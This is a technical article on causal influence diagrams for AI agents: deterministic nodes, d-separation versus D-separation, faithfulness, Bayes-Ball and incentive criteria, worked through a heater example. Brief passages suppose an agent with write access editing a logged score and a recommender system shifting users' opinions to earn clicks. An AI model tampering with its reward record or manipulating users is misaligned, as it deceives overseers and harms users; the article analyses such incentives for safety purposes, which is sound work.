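# Deterministic relations in causal graphs of AI agents and their incentives

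## Causal graphs, deterministic nodes and incentive diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent variables, its arrows show which variables influence which others, and special nodes mark an agent's decisions and the utility the agent tries to maximise. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what an AI agent has reason to observe, respond to or control, often before anyone has built it. The rules for reading these answers from the graph come from the general theory of causal graphs. They work best when every relationship is noisy, and they lose precision, sometimes badly, when one variable is an exact function of others.

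Suppose a room has two switches, each set on or off by a fair coin toss, and let X be the settings of both. The heater Y is on exactly when switch 1 is on, and switch 2 does nothing. The room's state Z (1 for warm, 0 for cold) matches the heater's state with probability 0.9. An agent sees both switches and the heater, makes a guess D about whether the room is warm, and receives utility U = 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its best policy is to guess "warm" when the heater is on and "cold" when it is off, for an average utility of 0.9.

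If the heater is hidden, the agent can read switch 1 instead and still score 0.9. It also scores 0.9 if the switches are hidden and the heater is visible. Its score falls to 0.5 only when both are hidden, so each observation adds nothing if the agent has the other. Yet the standard graphical rule classifies the switches as useless and the heater as possibly useful. The agent can exploit the fact that the switches completely determine the heater's state, but the arrow from X to Y records only that they influence it.

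### Reading independence off a graph

The graph in the heater example has the chain X → Y → Z → U, two arrows X → D and Y → D for what the agent sees, and an arrow D → U because the guess affects the score. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every link has a direction and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. A node's descendants are all the nodes that can be reached from it by following the arrows. A Bayesian network is such a graph together with a probability distribution for each node given its parents. For the switches, heater and room, the joint distribution is the product P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | y).

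Paths through such a graph are built from three shapes, and each behaves differently when someone learns the value of the middle node.

- In a **chain**, X → Y → Z, the switches are informative about the room until one knows the heater's state. After that they add nothing.
- In a **fork**, D ← Y → Z, a common cause links two effects. If the agent guesses by looking at the heater, its guess matches the room's temperature nine times in ten, though neither influences the other. Among cases with the same heater state, the link is gone.
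- In a **collider**, D → U ← Z, two arrows meet. Suppose the agent guesses by tossing a coin, so that guess and temperature are independent. Learn that the guess was right, and the guess now reveals the temperature exactly. Conditioning on a collider creates dependence where there was none, and so can conditioning on a descendant of it, such as a log file that stores the score.

d-separation turns these observations into a test. A set of nodes S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in S, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in S. If S blocks every path between A and B, then S d-separates A from B. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, give an algorithm that runs the test in time proportional to the number of arrows, and they build it on a theorem with two halves. The test is sound: whenever S d-separates A from B,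 the two are independent given S in every distribution that fits the graph. It is also complete: whenever S fails to separate them, at least one distribution that fits the graph makes them dependent. No test that looks at the arrows alone can find more independences than d-separation does.

Both halves are claims about the whole family of distributions that fit the graph. For the heater graph, this family includes a heater that always follows switch 1, one that usually follows it, and one that neither switch affects. Completeness guarantees a dependence in at least one member of the family, but not in any particular member.

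For a particular distribution, two conditions tie it to the graph:

- Markov condition: if S d-separates A from B, then A and B are independent given S.
- Faithfulness: if A and B are independent given S, then S d-separates A from B.

*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) cites a 1990 theorem of Verma and Pearl that the Markov condition holds for every Bayesian network. This includes networks with deterministic nodes. Faithfulness is an extra assumption that algorithms for inferring a graph from data commonly need, because they find independences by statistical tests and treat each one as evidence of a missing arrow or a blocked path.

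In the heater example, the Markov condition holds but faithfulness fails. An arrow joins Y and Z, so no set of nodes d-separates them. But the switches X determine the heater's state, so given X the heater is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. Y and Z are therefore independent given X, but the graph does not show this. Boeken and colleagues describe a slightly different case, in which a common cause has two noisy effects and a third child that copies it exactly. Conditioning on the copy makes the two effects independent, although by d-separation only the cause itself can block the path between them. D-separation, with a capital D, extends d-separation to identify some of the independencies it misses here.

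### Interventions, and why noise matters

The heater still affects whether the room is warm, even though Y and Z are independent given X. The intervention do(Y=1) sets Y to 1 from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. If someone jams the heater on, the arrow from X to Y no longer operates, and the room is warm with probability 0.9 whatever the position of switch 1. If someone jams it off, the probability is 0.1. The arrow Y → Z is therefore correct and represents a large effect.

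Passive observation cannot separate this effect from that of the switches, because "switch 1 off, heater on" never occurs unless someone interferes. The observed distribution therefore leaves the probability of a warm room in that situation undefined. Boeken and colleagues specify a network by its conditional distributions because these cover every combination of parent values, including those with probability zero, and so determine the effects of interventions. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seeing, doing and imagining, each with its own kind of probability. A deterministic node limits what can be learned by seeing, but it does not make the effects of doing harder to work out once the mechanisms are known.

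Those mechanisms usually take the form of a structural causal model. In *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), as in the wider literature, such a model has mutually independent noise variables outside the diagram and a function for each variable inside it. The function gives the variable's value from its parents and its own noise term, so every variable in the diagram is a deterministic function of those inputs. A common confusion is to conclude that determinism is therefore everywhere, and either ruins every causal graph or is harmless.

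Neither follows. Written out in this style, the heater example reads:

- Y = switch 1
- Z = Y if N = 0, and 1 − Y if N = 1, where N = 1 with probability 0.1

The deterministic nodes that cause trouble are variables whose values are completely fixed by other nodes in the diagram. Y is such a node because it has no noise term, so it cannot vary once its parent is known. Z is a function of Y and N, but N is not in the diagram and is not conditioned on, so Z still varies given everything upstream of it in the diagram.

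The same physical system can therefore have more or fewer deterministic nodes, depending on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose the exceptions all come from unseasonable weather, which reverses the heater's usual effect one day in ten, and the analyst adds a weather node W. Z is now deterministic, since Y and W fix it. Faithfulness fails in a new place, because given Y and W, the room's state Z is constant and so independent of the score U, despite the arrow Z → U.

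Diagrams of agents are especially prone to this. In the heater example, the utility is a deterministic node because the guess and the temperature determine it. Inference also works backwards, since anyone who knows the guess and whether it was right can work out the temperature. Once the agent adopts a policy without randomness, its decision also becomes a deterministic function of its observations.

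### The measure-zero defence

The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations require a coincidence. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which one variable affects another both directly and through an intermediate, with strengths α and β along the indirect route. When αβ = −1, the two routes cancel, and cause and effect look independent. The pairs (α, β) that satisfy this equation form a curve with zero area in the plane, so strengths drawn at random from any smooth distribution would satisfy it with probability zero.

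Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved a general version in 1993 for linear models with Gaussian noise, and Meek proved one in 1995 for discrete variables. In such proofs, an accidental independence makes some polynomial in the parameters equal to zero, and unless the polynomial is zero everywhere, its roots have zero volume. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) uses the same argument to defend its own version of the assumption. Boeken and colleagues extend the conclusion well beyond the classical cases. They show that among all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph, the faithful ones are open and dense. This means that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful.

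The heater example has a polynomial of its own. Let p be the probability that the heater is on for a given setting of the switches, and let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities of a warm room with the heater on and off. The covariance of Y and Z, given that setting of the switches, is

p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀).

Here q₁ − q₀ = 0.8, so the covariance is zero only if p is 0 or 1. The two switches have four joint settings, each with its own p, so the heater's behaviour is a point in a four-dimensional cube. Y and Z are independent given X only at the cube's sixteen corners, which have zero volume. The heater example should therefore never occur, according to the measure-zero argument.

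The violation occurs because an electrician fixed the heater's behaviour, which put its parameters at a corner of the parameter space rather than at a randomly drawn point. With the wiring fixed, only the switch probabilities and the room's response can vary, and the polynomial is zero for all their values. Every model in this restricted class is therefore unfaithful. This does not contradict the theorems. Boeken and colleagues say that their general result does not automatically carry over to restricted classes, and for the parametric classes they study, they require at least one faithful member, which the class of heaters wired to switch 1 lacks. For real-valued variables, they also study models whose conditional distributions have bounded densities. These models exclude any node that its parents fix exactly, because such a node has no conditional density.

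The same holds for any relation that someone builds in on purpose, such as a total and its components, a flag that a program sets when a reading crosses a threshold, or a reward that code computes from logged data. In *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026) note that unfaithful parameters have measure zero in networks of true-or-false variables, yet deterministic variables frequently violate faithfulness in practice. Their example is a chain A → B → C in which A fixes B, the same structure as the heater example. To address this, they allow only rules with probability strictly below 1 in the part of the program they want to learn, and keep exact logical rules in a background database.

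Another objection to the measure-zero argument, reported in *When Dependence Disappears*, is that it treats parameter values as equally probable over their ranges, whereas living systems gather around the values that balance. The paper retells Hesslow's old example of the birth control pill, which raises the risk of thrombosis directly but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, itself a risk factor, so the two effects might cancel. Andersen (2013), in *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters*, argues that evolved systems with mechanisms for maintaining equilibrium are highly likely to produce violations of faithfulness. The objection seems slightly overstated for *exact* cancellation, because the measure-zero argument works for any distribution with a density, however sharply it peaks. It fails only when the violating values have positive probability, and for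 a deterministic node they have probability one. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, finds that the traditional defences also fail for self-regulating devices such as the Watt governor, which holds an engine's speed steady, and that these violations differ from cancelling paths.

Andersen's point applies more strongly to near-violations, which cause the same difficulties for anyone working from data. Boeken and colleagues and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* both report, from 2013 work by Uhler and others, that the set of models with dependences too weak to detect has positive volume. Near-deterministic relations are one source of near-violations. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) says they are to be expected when variables are almost indistinguishable, as with measurements at neighbouring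 points on a climate grid. Suppose the heater fails to follow switch 1 once in a thousand times. Faithfulness now strictly holds, but a thousand records would contain only about one case in which the heater and switch differ, and no statistical test could separate their effects on the room from that.

Someone who knows nothing about the graph cannot tell from data alone whether faithfulness holds. According to *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026), the field has no principled way to choose between assumptions of this sort "other than mathematical beauty". People who draw diagrams of AI agents are often in a better position, because they may have built the system or can read its code, and so can know which nodes are deterministic without inferring it.

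### Diagrams with an agent in them

Everitt and colleagues define a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node: structure nodes for the environment, decision nodes, and utility nodes, which have no children. The parents of a decision are its observations, and the arrows into it are information links. Their results cover diagrams with a single decision D. One decision is enough to represent supervised learning, or choosing one overall policy in a longer task.

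A structural causal influence model adds to the diagram a function for every node except the decision, a noise variable for every node, and a probability distribution over the noise. The agent chooses the decision's function, called a policy, which maps the observations, and possibly some private randomness, to a decision. Once the agent has chosen a policy π, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model in which interventions have their usual meaning. An optimal policy maximises the expected total utility E[U], and V*(M) denotes that maximum in model M.

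Each main incentive concept has a definition, which applies to one fully specified model, and a criterion, which applies to the graph. In the table, pa is a particular set of observed values, V(x) is the value a variable V would take under do(X=x), and X(d) is the value X would take under do(D=d).

| Concept | Holds in a given model when | The graph admits it when |
|---|---|---|
| Material observation X | V*(M without X → D) < V*(M) | X is requisite: the other observations together with D do not d-separate X from the utility nodes downstream of D |
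| Value of information for X | X is material after one adds the link X → D | X is requisite after one adds the link X → D |
| Response incentive on X | for every optimal policy, some do(X=x) and some setting of the noise give D(x) ≠ D | a directed path from X to D survives after one deletes the links from all nonrequisite observations |
| Instrumental control incentive on X | for every optimal policy, E[U(X(d)) \| pa] ≠ E[U \| pa] for some alternative decision d | a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node |

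Value of information extends materiality from variables the agent already sees to unseen variables that are not downstream of its decision. In the heater example, the room's temperature Z has value of information because an agent that could read a thermometer before guessing would score 1 instead of 0.9.

A response incentive concerns a variable's influence on the decision, and a variable can have one without having value of information, or the other way around. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a program that predicts applicants' university grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Because the program already sees the school, learning the applicant's race as well would not improve the prediction, so race has no value of information. But the graph admits a response incentive on race, since a change in race could change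 the school and with it the predicted grade. The reverse holds in the thermometer case of the heater example, where Z would be worth knowing but no policy can respond to it, because no path leads from Z to the guess.

The formula for instrumental control contains a nested hypothetical, U(X(d)). In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender system chooses posts D, which shift a user's opinions X and earn clicks U. Here U(X(d)) is the number of clicks the system would get if the user saw the posts it would normally show, but held the opinions that some other posts d would have produced. If this changes expected clicks, the system's influence on opinions matters to its utility, separately from the other effects of its posts. The concept replaced a looser one. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that under an earlier definition,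 a chess program would always have an incentive concerning its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. Requiring a path from the decision to X removes such cases. In the heater example, the guess influences only the score, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the switches, the heater or the room.

The two papers order the quantifiers differently, which matters when checking a model by hand. Carey and colleagues require that, for every optimal policy, the inequality hold for *some* set of observed values with positive probability and *some* alternative decision d. The values may differ between optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues fix the observed values first and require the inequality to hold there under all optimal policies, leaving the choice of d implicit. Both versions lead to the same condition on the graph.

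### What it means for a graph to admit an incentive

The right-hand column of the table follows Everitt and colleagues' usage, in which a graph admits an incentive if *at least one* model that fits the graph has it. Carey and colleagues wrote "compatible with" for the same idea. If a graph does not admit an incentive, no model that fits the graph has it, whatever the model's functions and probabilities, but a particular model may lack an incentive that its graph admits.

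The heater observation shows the difference. Given the switches and the guess, the path Y → Z → U remains open, so Y is requisite and the graph admits value of information for it. Some model with these arrows must therefore make Y material, and one is easy to find. Let the heater disobey switch 1 one time in five and leave everything else alone. The best expected scores are then:

| The agent sees | Heater obeys switch 1 exactly | Heater disobeys one time in five |
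|---|---|---|
| Switches and heater | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Heater only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Switches only | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 0.74 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, because the agent follows switch 1, which matches the heater 80% of the time. Hiding the heater therefore lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.16 in the noisy model. In general, if the heater departs from its wiring with a small probability ε, the loss is 0.8ε, which approaches zero as the wiring becomes exact. The graph does not change with ε, so its implication for Y does not change either. Its implication for the switches is also the same, and it is correct in both columns: the heater and the guess d-separate X from U, and hiding the switches from an agent that can see the heater does not lower its expected utility.

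Determinism is not the only reason a model may lack an incentive that its graph admits. An open path from an observation to utility means that the observation may carry information about the score, but Everitt and colleagues stress that this information need not be useful. For example, a forecast might reveal that today's score will be high whatever the agent does, which gives the agent no reason to decide differently. The completeness of d-separation was therefore not enough to prove that their criterion for value of information is complete. They had to construct, for each graph with a requisite observation, a model in which seeing that observation raises the best attainable score.

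The models in such a proof may have any functions that fit the arrows. An analyst who knows that switch 1 fixes the heater has already ruled out most of these functions, including the noisy one in the table. For this analyst, "the graph admits value of information for Y" is still true but not very informative, because every model that supports it may have a heater unlike the one in the real room. Negative verdicts are safer because they hold for all models that fit the graph, including the deterministic ones. Even when a positive verdict is right about the model at hand, it doesn't show how large the value is. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, list this among the limits of graphical analysis, which can only distinguish an incentive to respond from no incentive at all. The verdict is the same for a heater that fails to follow its switch once in a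 thousand times and one that fails one time in five, though the agent loses 0.0008 when the first is hidden and 0.16 when the second is hidden.

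## Marking the deterministic nodes and reading independence

The heater graph gives imprecise answers because it does not record that the switches fix the heater's state. The first step of an analysis is therefore to mark each node whose parents fully determine its value. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) draws these nodes as double ovals. In the heater example, the heater Y and the score U are marked. The switches X have no parents and the room's state Z has its own noise, so both stay unmarked.

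An analyst can mark a node as deterministic without knowing the function that sets its value. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, call a variable functional if its parents determine it, whether or not anyone knows how. Their examples include the minimum driving age, which depends on the country, and a letter grade, which depends on the student's weighted average under a scheme the analyst may never have seen. An auditor who cannot read a program's source code can likewise mark its output as deterministic if she knows that the same input always produces the same output.

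Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) point out in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* that if one parent alone determines a marked node, the node's other incoming arrows are redundant. Suppose an analyst splits X into two nodes, one per switch, and draws arrows from both to the heater. The tests below will then treat the heater's state as undetermined until someone has observed both switches, although switch 1 alone determines it. Deleting the arrow from switch 2 corrects this.

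Some diagrams contain many deterministic nodes by design. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* treats every utility node as a function of its parents and describes a "canonical form" in which every uncertain variable that a decision affects becomes deterministic. For example, an oil prospector's drilling cost is uncertain and depends on whether she drills. In canonical form, the uncertainty moves to a new node, the cost *if* she drills, which her decision does not affect. The actual cost is then a function of the decision and the new node.

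### Four kinds of deterministic node

A test for independence treats all marked nodes alike, but they behave differently from one another under intervention, so it saves trouble to sort them while marking. They can be sorted by whether someone could set each node without changing its parents.

| Kind | Example | Could someone set it while its parents stay as they are? |
|---|---|---|
| Computed by a mechanism | The heater; a log file that stores the score | Yes, by jamming the heater or editing the file |
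| Defined | The average of three room temperatures; whether the guess is right | No |
| Chosen by a deterministic policy | The agent's guess, once its policy is fixed | Yes, but the agent may pick a new function if its situation changes |
| Second run of the same computation | A copy of the agent's program, run on the same readings | Yes for what one machine prints, no for what the program returns on those readings |

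For a node that a mechanism computes, do(Y=1) has one clear meaning, and the mark describes the system when nobody interferes with it. If the situation under study includes interference, such as a tenant who sometimes jams the heater on, the analyst should draw the override as another parent of Y. The heater is still deterministic, but the switches alone no longer determine its state. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) likewise adds a variable that records whether an intervention is applied, in order to compare the system with and without it.

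The only way to change an average is to change the values it is computed from. If three rooms are at 17, 18 and 19 degrees, their average is 18. Warming one room by 6 degrees or every room by 2 would raise it to 20, but the two changes may have quite different consequences. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) mentions medical variables of this sort, such as the label for an unusually large newborn, which follows from the birth weight.

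A score can be either a defined variable or a computed one. Whether the guess matches the room is a defined variable, so an agent can change it only by changing the guess or the room. The number in a log file is a computed variable, and an agent with write access can change it without changing either. An analyst who draws a single node for both assumes that nobody will tamper with the log.

A variable can sometimes be set to the same value in several ways that affect other variables differently. Mooij's example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, in which the water level has settled. Cutting down the side of the tub so that it overflows at a chosen height fixes the depth, but also changes the pressure at the drain and the flow through it. Sealing the tub at that height and filling it to the top gives the same depth but leaves the pressure and flow unchanged. The instruction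 do(depth = x) is therefore ambiguous, so Mooij's notation names both the variable that an intervention sets and the equation it replaces. Similarly, if a diagram calls for an intervention on a defined variable, such as an average, the analyst should record which of its parents will change.

A decision passes the sorting test, since an operator can overrule the agent's guess. It gets its own row because the agent supplies its function. If someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner, the wiring from switch 1 stays the same, but an agent retrained there would reverse its guesses. A decision should therefore be marked as deterministic only when the analysis concerns one particular policy without randomness, and left unmarked when the question is what optimal agents in general would do. Shachter's method for a series of decisions uses both treatments. It solves the last decision first,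 replaces it with a deterministic node, and then moves to the previous decision.

How to mark a repeated computation depends on what its node represents. Suppose a predictor runs a copy of the agent's program on the same switch and heater readings an hour before the agent does. Someone could tamper with either machine's printout, so each printout is an ordinary computed node. But what the program returns on those readings is a single fact, common to both runs. Nobody can make the program return "warm" in one run and "cold" in the other without changing the program or its input, which here includes any random seed.

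### Nodes that are almost deterministic

A heater that fails to respond to its switch once in a thousand times should usually be left unmarked, because marking a noisy node is a worse mistake than leaving a deterministic one unmarked. If the analyst leaves a deterministic node unmarked, the test finds fewer independences, but those it finds are real, because the Markov condition also holds for deterministic models. The missing mark can make an agent appear to have a reason to use an observation when it has none. If she marks a noisy node, the test can give false independences and so hide an incentive that the agent does have.

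The analysis is often worth running both with and without the mark. A conclusion that is the same in both runs does not depend on the wiring being exact. If the conclusions differ, the analyst needs to calculate the size of the effect, such as the 0.0008 of expected utility that the agent loses if this heater is hidden.

Whether 0.0008 is small enough to ignore depends on the stakes. If a right guess were worth 10,000 units of utility instead of 1, hiding the heater would reduce the agent's utility by about 8 units per guess. Repetition also matters, because a controller that reads the switch every second and errs once per thousand readings errs about 86 times a day. And if the agent gains from the exceptions and can cause them, their past frequency is a poor guide to how often they will occur.

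### D-separation

The second step is to read independences from the marked graph. Let K be the set of observed nodes and F the set of marked ones. Shachter defines the set F_K of nodes that K functionally determines by a recursion, in which Pa(i) stands for the parents of node i:

F_K = K ∪ {i ∈ F : Pa(i) ⊆ F_K}

One starts with the set of observed nodes, adds every marked node whose parents are all in the set, and repeats until no more can be added. In the heater example with only the switches observed, Y is added in the first round. If the agent follows a fixed policy, so that D is marked, D is added in the next round because both its parents are now in the set. U is not added because one of its parents, the room's state, is not in the set. With only the heater observed, no node is added. The heater's state reveals the position of switch 1, but the recursion runs only from parents to children.

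A path that visits no node twice is *active* given K if it meets two conditions:

- Every collider on the path is in K or has a descendant in K.
- Every other node on the path, including the two at its ends, is outside F_K.

K D-separates two sets of nodes if no active path connects them. The only change from ordinary d-separation is that F_K replaces K in the condition on non-colliders.

Mooij proves that D-separation given K is equivalent to ordinary d-separation given the larger set F_K. An analyst can therefore work out F_K by hand and then use any existing d-separation software, as long as she counts an end node in F_K as already separated. Conditioning on a collider can open a path, but the colliders that the recursion adds to F_K do not. A collider is added only if all its parents are in the set, and two of those parents sit next to it on the path and block it. Mooij credits this equivalence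 to Claude Code, an AI coding agent that he used while writing the paper.

### Bayes-Ball

Checking every path by eye is tedious in a large graph. Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm finds all the nodes that K D-separates from a set J in a single sweep, in time at most linear in the size of the graph. An imaginary ball starts at each node in J, as if it had just arrived from one of that node's children, and moves as follows.

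| The ball reaches | from a child | from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| an unobserved, unmarked node | It goes on to all parents and back to all children | It goes on to all children |
| an unobserved, marked node | It goes on to all parents | It goes on to all children |
| an observed node | It stops | It goes back to all parents |

The algorithm never repeats a move, so the ball cannot circulate for ever. It flags each node that sends the ball towards its children, even if the node has none. When no new moves remain, every node without a flag is independent of J given K.

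The rules for marked and unmarked nodes differ in one cell of the table. A ball that reaches a marked node from below does not turn straight back down. It can return only if it reaches an unobserved ancestor that is not itself fixed. If the observed nodes fix all the parents, the ball never comes back and the marked node never gets a flag. The algorithm thus accounts for F_K without having to compute it.

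To find what is independent of the room's state, we start the ball at Z. It travels up to the heater and down to the score.

- **With the heater observed**, the ball stops at Y, because it arrived from a child. At U it finds no children. It never reaches the switches, so X is independent of Z given Y.
- **With the switches observed**, Y is a marked node and passes the ball up to X, where it stops. Y never sends the ball to its children and ends without a flag, so Y is independent of Z given X.
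- **With nothing observed**, Y again passes the ball up to X, but X now sends it back down to Y and D. Both X and Y get flags, and either may carry information about Z.

If Y had no mark, it would send the ball back towards its children even with the switches observed and would end up with a flag, which is the result ordinary d-separation gives.

The probabilities agree with the sweep. Learning either that the heater is on or that switch 1 is on raises the probability of a warm room from 0.5 to 0.9. Learning both also gives 0.9.

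*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes another way to run the test, by rewiring the graph. The method first replaces each arrow out of an unobserved marked node with arrows from that node's parents, then applies ordinary d-separation. When only the switches are observed, the arrow Y → Z becomes X → Z. The heater and the room are then both children of X, so d-separation finds them independent given X. When the heater is observed, the chain X → Y → Z stays unchanged and Y blocks it.

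### Why ordinary d-separation cannot show all of this

The room's state is independent of the switches given the heater, and independent of the heater given the switches, but it depends on the switches and heater together. No graph can represent all three statements by d-separation.

The reason is a rule called the intersection property. In the form needed here, if A is independent of B given C, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together. Pearl and colleagues list it among the rules that separation in directed acyclic graphs always obeys. For probability distributions, they guarantee it only when the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. The heater example does not meet this condition, because four of the eight combinations of values for the switches and heater would require the heater to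 contradict its switch, so they never occur.

Two nodes joined by an arrow cannot be d-separated. A three-node graph that showed both that X is independent of Z given Y and that Y is independent of Z given X would therefore leave Z unconnected, which would make the room's state independent of the heater. An analyst who uses only d-separation has to give up one of the independences. The graph X → Y → Z does not show that Y is independent of Z given X. The graph with arrows from X to both Y and Z shows this, but not that X is independent of Z given Y. Both graphs satisfy the Markov condition, so observed data cannot be used to choose between them on that basis. Only X → Y → Z correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, because in the other graph jamming the heater on would not affect the room.

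D-separation can represent all three statements because it does not satisfy the intersection property. The graph keeps its correct arrow from heater to room, and the mark on Y adds the missing independence. If the heater fails to follow its switch with any probability strictly between 0 and 1, the conflict disappears. Every combination of switches, heater and room can then occur, so the intersection property holds again, and heater and room are no longer independent given the switches.

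### The average-of-variables example

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, derive the same conflict from an average. They take variables X₁, …, Xₙ, their mean Y, and a variable Z that equals Y plus independent noise. The individual values are independent of Z given the mean, and the mean is independent of Z given the individual values, because they determine it. They correctly conclude from the intersection property that no graph has d-separations that match these independences. They also claim that even D-separation "does not cover this case", and they propose replacing causal graphs with factored space models, which build every variable from independent factors.

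Whether Garrabrant and colleagues' remark about D-separation is correct depends on whether the end nodes of a path can block it. Y and Z are independent given all the Xs, and the path that might connect them is the arrow Y → Z, which has no interior nodes. If only interior nodes can block a path, nothing blocks this one, and the remark is correct. The remark is wrong if an end node determined by the observed variables can also block a path, because Y then blocks this one.

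Under the published definitions, a path is blocked when the observed nodes determine one of its end nodes. *On the Logic of Causal Models*, by Geiger and Pearl, uses the earlier name ID-separation and requires that no node on an active path be functionally determined by the observed set. Pearl and colleagues keep this wording for D-separation, and *Causal Networks* (2013) describes the rule in nearly the same terms. Shachter's condition covers every node that is not a collider, which includes the end nodes of a path. The standard reference for D-separation is *Identifying Independence in Bayesian Networks* (1990), by Geiger, Verma and Pearl. According to Mooij, its definition lists a determined end node and a determined fork as separate reasons for blocking a path.

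Mooij shows that this 1990 definition blocks the same paths as Shachter's, even though it does not mention determined nodes in the middle of a chain. If the observed set determines a chain node but does not contain it, the set also determines all the node's parents, one of which is the previous node on the path. Repeating this step upstream eventually leads to a determined fork, a determined end node or an observed node, and each blocks the path under either definition.

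The older wording needs one correction. Read literally, its rule that the observed set may determine "no node" would also exclude an observed collider, because any set determines its own members. In the heater example, observing the score would then never open the path between a coin-toss guess and the room's temperature, although learning the score makes the two dependent. Shachter's version avoids this by applying the rule only to nodes that are not colliders.

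There is also a shorter argument that D-separation must cover the average. Pearl and colleagues mark a node as deterministic by assuming that, given its parents, it is independent of *all* other variables, including its own descendants. For the average, this assumption includes the independence of Y and Z given the Xs. If D-separation missed that independence, it would miss one of the premises it starts from, and it could not be complete in the sense they claim.

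So the objection fails for D-separation as its inventors defined it, and holds only for a variant that ignores the ends of paths. The mistake is easy to make because the ends never matter in ordinary d-separation, where the three sets of nodes must be disjoint and so an end node can never be in the observed set. An end node can, however, be in F_K. Garrabrant and colleagues also complain more generally that variables can be independent without being D-separated. They are correct, but showing this takes different examples.

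### What D-separation misses

Shachter states a theorem that K D-separates two sets of nodes if and only if they are independent given K in every distribution that fits the graph and makes each marked node a function of its parents. D-separation is therefore complete in the sense that the arrows and marks alone imply no further independences. Because the theorem covers all possible functions, D-separation will not find an independence that depends on which function the system actually uses.

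One such case arises when a parent can be recovered from its child. In the heater example, the guess D and the score U together determine the room's state Z, so given D and U, Z is constant and therefore independent of the heater Y. D-separation does not detect this independence because its recursion never runs backwards from a child to its parents. Starting from D and U, the recursion adds nothing, and the arrow Y → Z remains an active path. Shachter mentions invertible functions as an interesting extension for future work.

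An analyst who knows the function can make this extension by hand. If the observed variables determine Z, she can add Z to the conditioning set, because conditioning on something already known changes nothing. Ordinary d-separation is still sound for the enlarged set, and it now implies that Y and Z are independent because Z is an end node inside the set.

A function can also ignore part of its input. Suppose the room also has a lamp that usually, though not always, follows switch 1. Someone who knows the heater's state knows the position of switch 1, so seeing both switches would tell them nothing more about the lamp. The marked graph has an arrow from X to the lamp, so it does not show this independence. It should not, because the same graph and marks also fit a lamp that follows switch 2, and in that case seeing the switches would help. Drawing the two switches as separate nodes shows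 which one matters to the lamp, but recovering switch 1 from the heater still requires the hand-made extension.

Two runs of the same program raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the agent and the predictor's copy both read the switches and the heater, and each guess has its own marked node. The guesses always agree, so the copy's guess determines the agent's. But each mark means only that *some* function determines the node, and the graph cannot show that both nodes use the same function. When only the copy's guess is observed, D-separation therefore treats the agent's guess as undetermined.

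In other cases the independence holds only for particular parameter values. Gorbach and colleagues take the sum and the difference of two independent standard normal variables. The covariance of the sum and the difference is the variance of one original variable minus the variance of the other. Both variances are 1, so the covariance is zero. Because the sum and the difference are jointly normal, they are therefore independent, even though the graph joins them through two common causes. If one variance were 1.1, the covariance would be 0.1 in absolute value and they would be dependent. Similarly, a prize awarded when two coins match is independent of each coin alone only because the coins are fair. Gorbach and colleagues present their example as a difficulty for methods that infer a graph from data.

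Finally, a parent may fix a node on its own, but only when the parent takes a particular value. Shachter describes a security system that works as long as its master control and at least one of two sensors are working. Knowing that the master control has failed is enough to know that the system is down, whatever the sensors do. The recursion still adds the system's node only after all its parents, because it tracks which variables are known and not their values. Inverting the function doesn't help much here either, since an analyst who knows only that the system is down cannot tell which part failed.

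When D-separation leaves two variables connected and the functions are known, the analyst can check whether the variables are independent by listing the possible cases. The switches, heater and room have only eight, because each of the four switch settings can occur with two room states. For each setting, the case where the room matches the heater has probability 0.225 and the other has probability 0.025. If there are too many cases to list, she can simulate the model instead, although a simulation can only show that a dependence is too weak to detect, not that it is exactly zero.

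## Simplifying or replacing the graph

An alternative to D-separation is to keep the ordinary d-separation test and change the graph. An analyst can delete a deterministic node, merge nodes that always take the same value, or replace the graph with a factored space model, in which every variable is a function of independent factors. Each change reveals independences that d-separation misses in the original graph, but also discards something that an incentive analysis may need.

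### Eliminating a deterministic node

Chen and Darwiche call the deletion *functional elimination*. The analyst draws an arrow from each parent of the node to each of its children, then deletes the node. In the heater example, the heater Y has one parent, the switches X, and two children, the room Z and the guess D. The arrow X → D already exists, so the only new arrow is X → Z. In the equations, "switch 1" replaces Y, so the room now matches switch 1 with probability 0.9. If the analyst removes several nodes, the order of removal doesn't affect the result.

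Chen and Darwiche prove that elimination preserves D-separation among the remaining nodes. Once all marked nodes have been eliminated, D-separation and d-separation are the same, so ordinary d-separation software can find every independence among the remaining nodes that the marks implied.

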